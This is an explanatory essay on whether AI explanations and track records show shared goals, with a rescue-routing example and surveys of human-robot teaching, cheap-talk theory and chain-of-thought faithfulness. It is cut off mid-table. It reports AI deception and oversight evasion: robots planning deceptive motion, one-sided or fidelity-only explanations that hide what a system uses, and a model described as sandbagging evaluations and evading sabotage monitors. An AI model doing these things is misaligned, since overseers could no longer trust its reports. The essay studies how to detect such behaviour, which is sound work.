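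For a harder comparison, another 28 people watched eight situations drawn at random, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. People who saw the chosen examples did not do significantly better than this group (*p* = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that people did well on strategies they had seen, but did worse if they had seen only the opposite strategy than if they had seen neither. After watching the car cut in front of others, they tended to assume that it always would.

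Huang and colleagues then made sure the examples covered every strategy the car could use. With that change, the chosen examples narrowly beat the random ones (*p* = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples with the same coverage did not significantly beat the original random ones (*p* = 0.159). This is thin evidence that modelling the observer helps. There is better evidence that one-sided examples do harm, since the number of helpful examples people had seen was closely correlated with their scores (*r* = 0.83). However, the researchers defined "helpful" only after seeing the data.

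One-sided experience could mislead the rescue crew in either direction. People who had seen the four-minute system take only the underpass might think it ignores risk, while people who had seen only detours might think it is as cautious as they are, a mistake that would put them in the water. The method also assumes that the observer already knows which features matter. If the system weighed something the crew had never considered, such as fuel, they would try to explain its choices by time and risk alone.

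Teammates who agree on a goal may also need to know the plan. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that partners can complete in several ways. In one, a person and a robot each collect a treasure from a maze whose doors open only while one partner stands on a button. For each strategy, the researchers identified the situations that occur in every successful run and showed them to people as pictures with a short text. People given these explanations explored more of the possible strategies and worked more efficiently with a new robot partner. Explaining strategies in this way addresses Bratman's condition that partners' plans mesh.

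### The Scout Exploration Game

In the studies so far, the machine's objective stayed fixed while people learned about it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied a harder case in which the robots were still learning what the person wanted. In its Scout Exploration Game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles to find a safe path from one corner to the opposite one. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold.

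Only the commander knows how much each of these four goals matters. At the start, the game assigns the commander percentages that add up to 100, for example with most of the weight on time. The scouts start by assuming 25% for each goal. The commander cannot see the terrain directly, steer the scouts or tell them the percentages. In each round of communication, each scout proposes one route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The limit of one proposal per round prevents the commander from controlling the scouts by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

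The scouts learn from this feedback in two ways. They assume that an accepted route probably serves the important goals better than a rejected one, and that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals can be accepted or rejected in eight combinations, and the scouts look for percentages that would make the combination they received a more useful correction than the other seven.

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of three groups. After they removed people who failed attention checks and a further 13 statistical outliers, 135 participants remained, 45 in each group. The scouts planned and learned in the same way for everyone, and only the messages differed:

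- **Proposals only.** The scouts described the route and nothing else, for example that a scout proposed to follow the blue path.
- **Brief explanation.** One more sentence gave the benefit of the route, for example that it was among the best 1% for saving time.
- **Full explanation.** The scouts also described the costs, such as less exploration and less gold, and how their estimates of the four goals' importance were changing.

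The researchers tracked three sets of percentages. The first was the commander's true priorities. The second was the scouts' current estimate of those priorities, which guided their routes and so served as their own values. The third was the commander's estimate of those values, which participants gave by moving four sliders. Comparing the first two shows how well the scouts understood the commander, and comparing the last two shows how well the commander understood the scouts.

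For each comparison, Yuan and colleagues used *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. Four goals make six pairs, so if there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that both lists rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by six. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. If the commander ranks time first, devices second, exploration third and gold fourth, and the scouts swap only the first two, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

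Explanations helped the scouts understand the commander. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, that corresponds to getting 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant. The benefit of explanations appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end.

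An earlier simulation of the same kind of teaching helps to explain why better messages to the commander helped the scouts learn more. In Fisac, Gates and colleagues' *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a simulated person and a robot had to cook one of four recipes, and only the person knew which. They made the right dish 97% of the time when the person chose actions with the robot's beliefs in mind and the robot took this into account, but only 46% of the time when neither did so. The simulated person always knew what the robot believed. Real commanders do not, but the scouts' explanations gave them some of that information, so they could target their corrections better.

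Explanations also helped people understand the scouts. Participants who saw only proposals watched the scouts and judged their routes, but they were no better at estimating the scouts' values at the end of the game than at the beginning (*p* = 0.776). Both groups with explanations improved. The full-explanation group was significantly more accurate than the other two from the halfway point, while the brief-explanation group was more accurate than the proposals-only group only at the end.

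The full explanations described how the scouts' estimates were changing, and participants then used sliders to answer questions about those estimates. To some extent, the test therefore measured whether people had taken in what was on the screen, which makes the advantage of full explanations less surprising. Better understanding also did not lead to better teaching, since the scouts learned about as much from the group given brief explanations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy playing the game to use the extra detail, or may not have needed it to choose among eight responses.

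Kendall's measure also ignores the size of the differences between priorities. Priorities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% correlate perfectly with priorities of 85, 10, 4 and 1%, although a scout with the second set would sacrifice far more to reach its first goal. The crew and the four-minute system differ in how much they would sacrifice for a goal, which a comparison of rankings can miss.

### Understanding without more trust

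Participants in the Scout Exploration Game also reported how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, but they differed clearly in how well they understood the scouts and how well the scouts understood them.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons. First, they argue that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that a short game with better-aligned scouts may not change people's view of the scouts' social intelligence. Second, the scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the far corner eventually, so people may have trusted them with or without an explanation.

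The second reason seems stronger because it fits the Michigan simulation, in which a robot with the wrong weights lost little trust in a safe town. A misjudged priority in the scouts' game meant losing some gold or time, and participants received the same course credit either way. The result shows that trust ratings can miss a real difference in understanding, so a designer who looked only at trust might have concluded that the explanations did nothing. It does not show that explanations never affect trust, since a modest effect could be hard to detect with 45 people in each group.

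### How much people can take in

The scouts had four goals, but many systems balance far more. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanation methods. As the number of reward features grew, participants needed more mental effort and understood less. Stating the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. The next best method was abstraction, which merges several features into a broader one. In the most complex cases, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

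The two most effective methods both described the reward function. In their 2021 plan for such an experiment, Sanneman and Shah had expected descriptions of the weights to work best in simple settings and demonstrations to work best in complex ones. The results did not match this prediction, at least when complexity meant more features. Demonstrations require people to infer the weights, which presumably gets harder as the number of weights grows.

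Sanneman's (2023) MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, extends the comparison to people doing other tasks at the same time and to teams with more agents. Across the experiments, giving people direct and complete information about the reward function increased their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user. Participants gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few.

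Someone still has to choose the abstractions. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automate the choice with a method from information theory. Call the features X, the reward Y and the groups that the explanation uses Z. The method looks for the groups that

maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

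The first term is how many bits of information the groups preserve about the reward. The second is how many bits they carry about the features, which measures how complex the explanation is. A larger β penalises complexity more and produces broader groups.

For example, a map might have eight equally common kinds of road, to which the system assigns danger scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Naming the exact kind of road takes three bits, while calling it "safe" or "dangerous" takes only one. A person who hears just that label and guesses the average score for the group will be wrong by only half a point.

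In experiments on navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported a higher workload when explanations were more complex by this measure. When the groups predicted the reward less accurately, people understood the features and weights less well. They were also worse at judging the resulting behaviour in the navigation task, but this pattern did not appear in the colour task, which needed more complicated pictures. Sanneman and colleagues conclude that how the groups are presented matters as well as what they contain.

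A grouping that summarises the system's reward well may still obscure the point on which a team disagrees with it. If the crew regards one of the four "safe" roads as deadly because of fallen power lines, the label won't show that the system scores that road at 2. The crew needs to see the distinctions that matter to its own goals, but the method preserves those that affect the system's reward.

Whether teammates understand a system also depends on when they get information about it. Another chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes explanations, which usually come after a decision, from displays that show what a system is doing as it acts. People under heavy workload generally cannot absorb a long explanation. Some researchers conclude that teams should rely more on real-time displays, especially for systems that keep learning, because what people know about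 them goes out of date. Others think that operators in demanding conditions will be too busy for these displays as well, and that transparency has to come from training, briefings and reviews. The ambulance crew could combine the two approaches by learning about the rate of four minutes in a briefing and seeing only the route and its forecast risk on the night.

### Honest by design

The systems in these experiments reported their objectives truthfully because researchers had built them to do so. The scouts' explanations drew on the same estimates that guided their routes, and the self-driving car drove in the best way for the weights it was teaching. A participant who understood the explanation therefore also understood the system. The experiments tested whether participants understood the explanations, but didn't test whether the systems were honest.

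Even well-meaning designers may not be able to guarantee that the reward function they display matches a trained system's objective. If it doesn't, the crew would understand the displayed function but be wrong about the system's objective.

The same techniques can also be used to deceive people. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, since a robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also choose movements that lead to a false inference. Teaching by example could work the same way. If the algorithm were set to teach a rate of ten minutes instead of the true four, it could leave out the flooded night and show only occasions when the system took a detour. Every example would be genuine, but people would infer the wrong rate because they tend to generalise from one-sided examples.

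A statement of good intentions is even easier to produce. The National Academies committee cites an experiment by Panganiban, Matthews and Long (2020) in which an autonomous system's message of benevolent intent improved trust and collaboration. But a system with a different objective could display the same message.

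## When is an explanation evidence of shared goals?

An explanation is evidence that an AI system shares its team's goals only to the extent that a system with different goals would have been less likely to give it. Suppose the planners' system sends the ambulance crew a message before the storm, explaining that it weighs the safety of everyone in the vehicle against how long trapped people have to wait. Both the four-minute system and one that used the crew's own rate could truthfully send this message.

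*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which the message should change the crew's mind. Write A for "the system is aligned" and E for "the system gives this explanation":

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose the crew starts out 80% confident that the system is aligned, and that an aligned system would give the explanation with probability 0.95. If a misaligned system would give it with probability 0.90, the crew's confidence should rise to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.18), or about 0.81. If a misaligned system would give it with probability 0.20, the same explanation should raise it to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.04), or 0.95. The rule also gives the right level of confidence if the system is asked to explain itself and gives some other answer:

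| Chance that a misaligned system gives the explanation | Confidence if the system gives it | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The explanation may be identical in both rows, so the crew cannot tell from its wording or clarity how strong the evidence is. They need to know how easily a misaligned system could have produced it. The last column offers a rough check, because the explanation should not raise the crew's confidence much if a different answer would have lowered it only a little.

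A misaligned system that sends a reassuring message once will probably send it every time, so the crew learns almost nothing from the tenth message that it didn't learn from the first. Ten messages of the weaker kind would bring the crew's confidence to about 87% if they were independent.

### Why reassurance is cheap

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender can lie without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy, a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

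A formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a graduate course at MIT, can be applied to an example. Suppose calls vary in urgency from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely, and only the planners' system can see the level. The crew chooses how much risk to take, also from 0 to 10, and wants the risk to equal the urgency. The system always wants the crew to take one point more risk than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the risk taken and the risk it wanted. If the crew took every report at face value, the system would add a point to each, and the crew would then have reason to stop believing the reports.

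The system and the crew can sustain at most two messages, one for urgency below 3 and one for urgency above it. The crew responds with the middle of each range, 1.5 or 6.5. At an urgency of exactly 3, the system would like the crew to choose 4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of 3. If the system wanted a response at least 2.5 points higher than the crew did, the crew could learn nothing from its messages.

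In this example the crew knows how far the system's preferences differ from its own, but a crew that asks whether the system shares its goals doesn't know this. Aligned and misaligned systems both want the crew to follow their assignments, the aligned system because the assignments are good for the crew and the misaligned system because they advance its own objective. Wolitzky notes that if a sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative. Both systems would say "You can trust me", so the message doesn't help the crew tell them apart.

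There is an exception when the receiver has more than two options. Wolitzky describes a seller who knows what two goods are worth to a buyer and only wants to sell one or the other. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe that claim, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a system that only wanted the crew to keep using it might honestly report which of its two routing modes suits them better. The crew would benefit from the advice without learning whether the system shares their goals.

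The theory assumes a sender who picks messages for its own advantage, which probably doesn't describe every AI system. But an explanation can mislead even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. If developers train a system on people's approval of its explanations, it may learn to give the kind people approve of, whatever its goals are. The two probabilities compared in Bayes' rule, that a system would give this explanation if it shares people's goals and if it doesn't, would then be as close together as if the system had planned to deceive.

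*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Designers who want explanations to count as evidence have to move them towards verifiable disclosure. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) surveyed "assurances", their term for components that designers build into autonomous systems to bring users' trust to an appropriate level. They concentrated on assurances about whether the system is competent and predictable and whether the situation is normal. They set aside the belief that the system acts in the user's interest and does not deceive, the belief that cheap talk is least able to support.

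### Explanations that make wrong answers persuasive

In most experiments on persuasion by AI explanations, people judge whether an answer is correct, not whether a system shares their goals. The experiments are still relevant because they test whether explanations lead people to accept good advice more often and bad advice less often, as useful explanations would.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI system in earlier studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their scores. They therefore chose questions on which the system and the people were about equally accurate. In total, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence,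 while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. Participants earned more for correct answers and found out after each review whether they were right.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its recommendation, not a significant difference. Within that average, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with the logic questions. But on the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

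The logic questions show why an explanation can be such weak evidence. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, and matched the arguments in tone and length. The system could therefore present a sensible argument for whichever answer it recommended, and people could learn whether the answer was right from the argument only if they found flaws in it.

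Language models produce such arguments automatically. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to check. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation. The last column below follows from the precision and recall that the researchers report:

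| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". A one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5, so it did give people some information. The researchers measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points in the last column could easily be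 chance. The arguments for and against look the most promising, because they were the only format that clearly moved the two columns in opposite directions.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI system's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The answer alone did not change their confidence, but the explanation raised it.

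Yet the same team found a large benefit on LSAT questions. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5% of the system's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer, and they also agreed with it more often when it was right. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for this comparison and for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying error. The result is still plausible, because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the text of the question and is therefore more likely to notice a bad argument. A crew has no such text for checking a message about what a system values.

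### Explanations that hide what a system uses

Unlike the researchers in the studies above, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to deceive their participants. They tested whether an explanation could match nearly all of an unacceptable system's decisions and still make the system look acceptable.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts a system should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether defendants had previously been in jail or failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. They also built three simpler sets of rules that imitated the classifier's decisions, and presented these as explanations of it.

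Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Decisions matched | Students who trusted the system |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race and gender, and the two facts students wanted | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
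| An explanation with only the two facts students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large for the small group size to explain. The instructions had also warned students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the flattering versions still trusted the system.

Such explanations are possible because facts about people are often correlated. Suppose, in a variation on the rescue example, that a routing system avoids poor districts and that nearly all the poor districts in the region lie on low ground. "The system avoids low ground" would then predict almost every assignment it makes. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this kind of match *fidelity*, and they prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while naming none of the features the system uses. A *faithful* explanation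 meets a stricter standard because it must name the factors that produced the decision. To tell a faithful explanation from one that only predicts well, the crew would need a case where poverty and low ground don't coincide, such as a poor district on a hill.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps seem to be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses them to reach its answer. But they may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

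*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested this by giving misleading hints to 12 open-weight models. It found 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place.

These figures put an upper limit on how much a reader can conclude when a model doesn't mention a hint. Even if a model never mentions hints that had no effect on it, an answer that mentions no hint is only about 1.5 times as likely when no hint influenced the model as when one did. When neither the answer nor the reasoning mentions a hint, the ratio is about 8.5, which is much stronger evidence that no hint influenced the model. But people who work with a model often cannot read its full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google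 and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries.

A model may also reach an answer by a bad argument without admitting it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which models took plainly illogical shortcuts, and examines whether the models "knew" they were doing so. People confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers. In a separate session, the model identified an illogical step in all 13, but it also flagged 40 of its other 56 answers. Its flags were therefore weak evidence that it recognised those particular errors, and even weaker evidence that it noticed them while writing.

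The evidence from newer systems is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they concern what it can do more than what it tends to do.

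OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better, to the extent that the flags depended on reading that reasoning. Flags based only on the model's actions would not have this problem.

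Reading a model's reasoning is still useful when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, because hiding them would make it perform worse. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The value of a chain of thought as evidence therefore depends on how much a model can work out without one.

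That could change with the design of models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. These transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before producing any text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

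### Explanations as tests

Explanations can help people check whether an AI system is aligned. They can reveal a misaligned objective that good behaviour has concealed, provided that the system's objective determines what the explanation contains.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns a reward function from examples of driving. In every example with a dog, the dog is with a person, and the driver stops. The car might learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All of these rules fit the examples equally well, but only some would make the car stop for a dog on its own. More examples from the same streets would not help if none of them included a dog on its own.

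Their method looks for the error by asking the car to explain itself:

1. The system works out how probable each reward function is, given the examples, and adopts the most probable one.
2. A tester picks a situation from the examples, such as a person crossing with two dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward.
3. The system reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.
4. If the explanation looks wrong, the system offers another one, based on a different reward function that also fits the examples. The tester chooses the one closer to the correct reasoning.
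5. The system revises its probabilities, and the process repeats until it passes every test.

If a car had learned to stop only for people, its explanation would give dogs little weight. The tester could see from this that the car might hit a stray dog, although neither the tester nor the car had ever encountered one. An aligned car and a misaligned one would behave identically in ordinary driving, but their explanations would differ, so the explanation is evidence of whether the car shares the tester's goals.

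Under ideal conditions, each choice between two explanations halves the number of remaining possible reward functions, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99% of them. The calculation assumes that the explanations point in random directions, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not. In simulations of five simple environments, more examples of behaviour stopped improving the learned rewards after a certain point, but feedback on explanations continued to improve most of them.

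The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. The saliency maps in this study showed how strongly a feature affected the reward but not in which direction, so the tester could see that dogs mattered but not whether the car would seek them out or avoid them. In the dog-walking environment, a system trained with feedback on these maps lost 15.6 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a system trained without explanations and 2.0 for the best possible system. When the explanations included the direction, the loss almost exactly matched that of the best possible system.

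Two assumptions limit what the method can show about a team. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester always judges explanations correctly, and they report no trials with human testers. They also compute each explanation directly from the learned reward function, so the system cannot misreport that function, whereas a language model describing its goals in a paragraph could misreport them.

### What makes an explanation harder to fake

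An explanation is harder to fake if it commits the system to predictions that the team can check. The message that the planners' system weighs safety against time is compatible with every assignment it could make. If the system instead displayed a rate of ten minutes per point of risk, it would have to choose the ridge road on the flooded night. The planners could enter that night's forecast in advance and see which road it chose. If the four-minute system falsely displayed the ten-minute rate, it could pass only by giving up the assignment it preferred. The check works only in a situation where the two rates lead to different choices, and only if the system cannot tell the test from a real assignment.

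A team can also change one input at a time and see whether the explanation still fits. If a system's stated reason for avoiding a district is its low ground, planners can keep the height and the forecast the same and change only the district's average income. If the assignment changes, the explanation left something out. Researchers in the study of misleading hints used a similar idea when they controlled what information a model received and then looked for it in the model's reasoning. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more of their law students explore the bail classifier by asking, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but these students could ask about the factor that a fixed explanation had hidden.

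People do take inconsistencies into account when they notice them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. A source gives people something to check outside the model. The ambulance crew, for example, could check the flood forecast against the upstream gauge.

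Finally, an explanation is stronger evidence of shared goals if it comes from the process that produces the decisions, as the scouts' messages did in the Scout Exploration Game. People need to verify this connection before relying on it, which a crew looking at a screen usually cannot do. A language model's written reasoning partly reveals the process, and examining its internal computations might reveal more. OpenAI similarly concluded that its tests of Astra underscore the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

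## What does a record of good behaviour show?

Different objectives can lead to the same choices, so a system's record of good behaviour may not show that it shares people's goals. The record may still seem better evidence than the system's messages, because people can see what came of its choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. They found that the same behaviour is also optimal for a large set of other reward functions, a problem they called *degeneracy*. The problem remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state of its environment. In the extreme case, a reward function that scores every outcome as zero makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record.

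Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A system that subtracts two points per minute and eight per point of risk always makes the same choices as the four-minute system. But on a dry day, even a system that ignores risk would choose as the crew does.

Observing a system in more varied conditions narrows down the goals it could have. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness, observers can recover the reward function up to a constant if they see the agent act in sufficiently different environments. A team needs much less information than that, because it only has to know that the reward weights lie in the region where the system's best choices are also best by the team's standard. Researchers call this region the *aligned reward polytope*.

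### Bad goals and bad planning

That result assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about an AI system that learns what people want by watching them, but the mathematics is the same when people watch an AI system.

They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the first into the second, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The four-minute system's record therefore fits a competent agent that accepts a point of risk to save four minutes. It also fits an agent with the opposite goals that always picks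 the worst option by its own standard, and an agent with no goals that follows a fixed list of instructions.

A more ordinary alternative causes the same problem. Suppose a system uses the crew's rate of ten minutes but estimates every risk at 40% of its true size. It will make the same choices as the four-minute system on every road and in all weather, so people cannot tell the two apart by watching them in divergent situations. For now, they are equally dangerous to the crew. But if engineers correct the first system's risk estimates, it will start choosing as the crew would, whereas the four-minute system has no such error to correct.

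Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, because a few extra lines of code can build each of them from the policy. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length. Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

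They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about the goals or the planner, which they cannot derive from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. If a colleague runs for a train and misses it, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. It is less clear which assumptions suit a machine, because its mistakes may be quite unlike a person's. But a team can often observe more than a machine's choices. If the planners' system displays the risk it is using for each road, the crew can compare those figures with the river gauge to see whether the system is misreading the risk.

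### Goals that come apart after training

Training can leave the same ambiguity, as it did for the self-driving car whose examples never included a dog on its own. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this failure and shows that it may result from training in an environment that does not distinguish between two goals.

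In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most of the training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner did just as well there as one that looked for the cheese. They call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are *distinguishing*, or divergent.

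With a standard training method, which drew mazes at random from a fixed mix, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. A small share can fail to correct the mouse because pursuing the wrong goal rarely reduces the mouse's reward. If 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner succeeds in at least 99% of them, so its training record looks almost perfect.

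Earlier training can also have lasting effects that a recent record does not show. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Most learned to reach one object in the first stage of training and a different one in the second. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

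The agents' preferences between objects were quite consistent, even though nothing in this training had required them to choose. In about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents also kept pursuing features of their first goal after a second stage of training that did not reward those features. Large AI systems may behave differently from small networks in toy mazes, but they also go through several stages of training, and good behaviour on the latest task may not show what remains from the earlier stages.

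### What 300 flawless tasks show

Suppose the planners' system has made 300 assignments, and the crew would have endorsed every one. If each assignment has a chance *p* of being bad, the chance of 300 good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the crew can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that future tasks will resemble past ones.

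Now suppose that only one task in a hundred is divergent. The other successes show that the system is competent but are no evidence about its goals. About three of the 300 tasks were informative. Solving (1 − *q*)³ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 63% on *q*, the chance that the system will act against the crew's standard in a divergent situation. A longer record lowers the bound only slowly:

| Flawless tasks | Divergent tasks among them | Upper bound on misconduct in divergent situations (95% confidence) |
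|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1% |

Even the 63% figure assumes that three divergent tasks took place. A random set of 300 tasks has about a 5% chance of containing none. If the crew knows only that 1% of all tasks are divergent, then a system that misbehaves in every divergent task would fail 1% of the time overall, and 300 flawless tasks only just rule that out.

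The crew could learn as much about the system's goals from 300 divergent tasks as from 30,000 ordinary ones, so it has good reason to look for divergent tasks or create them.

### Finding situations where goals conflict

The National Academies committee recommends that researchers describe decisions as *situation structures*, an idea from the theory of social interdependence. A situation structure is usually a two-by-two table that shows two parties' choices and the outcome for each party under every combination. The committee wants to use these tables to compare trust studies and design test environments, but a team could also use them to find situations where goals conflict.

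On the flooded night, for example, the crew can follow the system's assignment or ask a human planner to check it. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always leads to the road the crew would prefer. Each cell below gives the total cost in minutes, first at the crew's rate and then at the system's:

| | Crew follows | Crew checks |
|---|---|---|
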